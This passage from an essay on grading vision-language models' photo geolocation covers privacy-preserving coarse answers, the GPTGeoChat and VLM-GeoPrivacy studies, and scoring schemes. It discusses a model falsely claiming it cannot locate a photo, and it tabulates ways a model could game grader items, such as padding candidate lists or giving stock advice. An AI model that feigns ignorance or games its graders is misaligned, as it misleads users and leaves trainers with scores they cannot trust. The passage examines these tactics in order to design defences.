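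For most questions about where a photograph was taken, a provisional list of answers does little harm if the model makes clear that it is provisional. The model can therefore give the list and ask for an uncropped version in the same message. Asking first would make the user wait for information the model already has. When another program will process the output, nobody is there to answer a question, so the model should list the missing evidence in a separate field.

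### Coarse on purpose

A model can also give a vague answer deliberately to protect somebody. Naming the street in a stranger's holiday picture may help a stalker, while naming only the country usually won't. A grader that penalises every vague answer would train the model to stop taking this precaution.

*Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations in which people questioned GPT-4V about where photographs were taken. Annotators recorded what each reply revealed at five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, name of the exact place, and coordinates. A moderating model has to flag any reply that reveals something new at a protected level or finer. The photograph's owner or an administrator chooses the level, because a travel influencer may want people to find the exact spot and a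 private person may not.

Prompted commercial models spotted leaks of the country or city about as well as specially trained ones. For leaks of the restaurant or building, moderators seemed to need training on labelled examples.

Removing place names from an answer isn't enough to withhold a location. In one of the conversations, GPT-4V had named only the United States when the user asked about the menu on a food truck. It then pointed out a phone number with the area code 504, which belongs to the New Orleans region. The area code would have revealed the location even without the city's name. A differential answer can leak a location in more ways, because its clues and its advice on what to check can both identify a place that its candidates leave vague.

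VLM-GeoPrivacy also requires the model to choose how specific a location to give. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, selected 1,200 photographs with sensitive features, such as visible people, private spaces or political events. Annotators judged from each picture whether a model should give the exact location, give only the city or country, or abstain. They expected the exact location for a replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, but no location for a protest in Kyiv.

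The researchers tested 14 models. The table shows how some of them responded to a simple question about where the photograph was taken.

| Model | As specific as annotators wanted | Too specific | Not specific enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

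o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotators almost equally often but made opposite mistakes, so a single accuracy figure would hide the difference. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers chose the photographs for their sensitivity, so the rates don't apply to current models or everyday pictures.

The rates also don't distinguish a model that withholds a location from one that doesn't know it. GPT-4.1-mini revealed too much 29.5% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the larger GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues think this is probably because smaller models are less sure of the location and abstain more. If so, a model can look better at protecting privacy because it is worse at geolocation, and further training on geolocation could remove the protection.

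The annotators' expectations also suit some users better than others. Yang and colleagues assume that the person asking may not be the one who shared the photograph, and they treat politically sensitive events as cases for abstention. But journalists need to verify pictures of protests, and such a rule would forbid what fact-checkers did when they located the burial picture from Minab. Whether a precise location is acceptable depends partly on who is asking and why, which the photograph alone can't show.

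### Should the model admit that it is withholding?

Suppose a model recognises a private house in Porto but deliberately gives only the country. It could disclose that it is withholding the rest, or falsely imply that it can't be more specific.

The main argument for having the model admit that it is withholding a location is that pretending not to know misleads the user about the photograph. A fact-checker who reads "there isn't enough here to identify the city" may report that nobody can verify the location. A user who knows that the model is holding back can explain that the photograph shows their own house, or ask somebody else. OpenAI's 2025 ranking also supports admitting it, since it puts refusing above a lie of omission, and a lie of omission above an outright lie.

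Pretending not to know would also interfere with calibration. If the model assigns 90% probability to Porto but replies that it has no idea which city it is, a proper scoring rule will penalise the reply. If the trainer exempts such replies, the model can avoid hard questions without penalty.

If the model refuses only when it knows the answer, a stalker can infer from a refusal that the house can be identified and that another tool may do it. A stalker could also ask about one city after another until the reply changes. OpenAI uses a similar argument to say that a model should answer as if it didn't know when a straightforward answer would reveal confidential instructions or hazardous information. The 2025 rule doesn't mention the locations of photographs. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition gives more emphasis to private personal information in the rules that users can't override,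 which makes it more pressing to decide whether the rule should cover those locations.

The model can avoid most of the leak without lying if it refuses consistently. It could say "I don't narrow down pictures of private homes beyond the country" for every such picture, including those it can't place. The reply then depends on what anyone can see in the photograph, so it doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the house. OpenAI approves of the same approach when a user asks whether secret instructions contain a particular word, because the model would have refused whether or not the word was there. The drawback is that the model also refuses people who ask about their own homes.

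For photographs, this makes it better for the model to admit when it is withholding detail. The grader can encourage this by scoring probabilities only down to the level of detail the model is allowed to give, and by treating "I won't narrow this down" and "I can't narrow this down" as different answers. When a model answers "I can't", a trainer could check whether that is true by asking it about the same photograph in a private test where it may answer fully.

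### Three answers to one photograph

Return to the road in Galicia, with the signposts cropped out. The label says Galicia, no privacy rule applies, and the best available probabilities are 45% for Galicia, 45% for northern Portugal and 10% for elsewhere. Here are three replies to grade:

- **Confident:** "This road is in Galicia, Spain. The flat, wide signpost on the verge is typical of the region."
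- **Vague:** "It is hard to be certain, but this looks like somewhere in Europe. You could try a reverse image search."
- **Ranked:** "Northern Portugal is slightly more likely (50%) than Galicia in Spain (40%), with 10% for elsewhere. The white walls, red hipped roof and eucalyptus fit both. A flat, wide signpost would favour Galicia. Is there an uncropped version?"

For the Brier scores, we assume that Europe has 100 regions of equal prior probability, and we spread each answer's unassigned probability evenly over the regions it doesn't name.

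| Item | Confident | Vague | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the list | Yes | Only within "Europe" | Yes, second |
| Brier score on this photograph | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Expected Brier score on photographs like it | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Granularity | Region | Continent | Region |
| Cited clues that are visible | 0 of 1 | None cited | 3 of 3 |
| Next step | None | Would fit any photograph | Names an object and what it would show |
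| Length | 18 words | 20 words | 38 words |

The confident answer scores highest on this photograph because its guess happened to be right, but it has the lowest expected score. The ranked answer has the highest expected score, even though it put the wrong region first and would fail a test of only the top candidate. Its probabilities are slightly off, which lowers its score by about 0.005 points on average.

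The items shouldn't simply be summed, because a model could then offset an invented signpost by being brief. A trainer could instead fail the whole explanation if it contains an invented clue, and leave the probability score unchanged.

A program can check four of the items, while clues and advice usually need a judge that can see the picture:

| Item | Who checks it | How a model could game it | Defence |
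|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the list | Program | List dozens of places | Limit the list or charge for each entry |
| Probabilities | Program | Repeat one place under several names | Map names to fixed places that don't overlap |
| Granularity | Program | Add an invented street to a correct city | Score a separate probability for the street |
| Visible clues | Judge | Cite the sky and the road surface | Mark whether each clue favours its candidate |
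| Next step | Judge | Suggest a reverse image search every time | Give no credit for advice that fits any photograph |
| Length | Program | Drop an awkward candidate | Charge only for words above a limit |

Even the items a program grades depend on turning free text into places and numbers, which may need a language model. This seems fairly reliable for granularity, since the automatic labels in VLM-GeoPrivacy for how specific a reply was matched human judgement in 96% of 640 samples. Judging clues is harder, as the imprecise marks for individual explanations in *GeoRC* show.

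A trainer who has the uncropped photograph can partly replace the judge in grading the suggested next step, by following the advice and seeing whether the model's probabilities change. The ranked answer asks for a signpost. With the frequencies from the earlier invented example, showing the model a flat, wide signpost should move its odds from 4 to 5 against Galicia to 12 to 1 in favour. Advice that never changes the probabilities when followed deserves no credit, however sensible it sounds. Advice to run a reverse image search can also pass this test if the trainer supplies results that contain a copy of the photograph, so a program that follows the advice would sometimes credit a stock suggestion that a judge had rejected.
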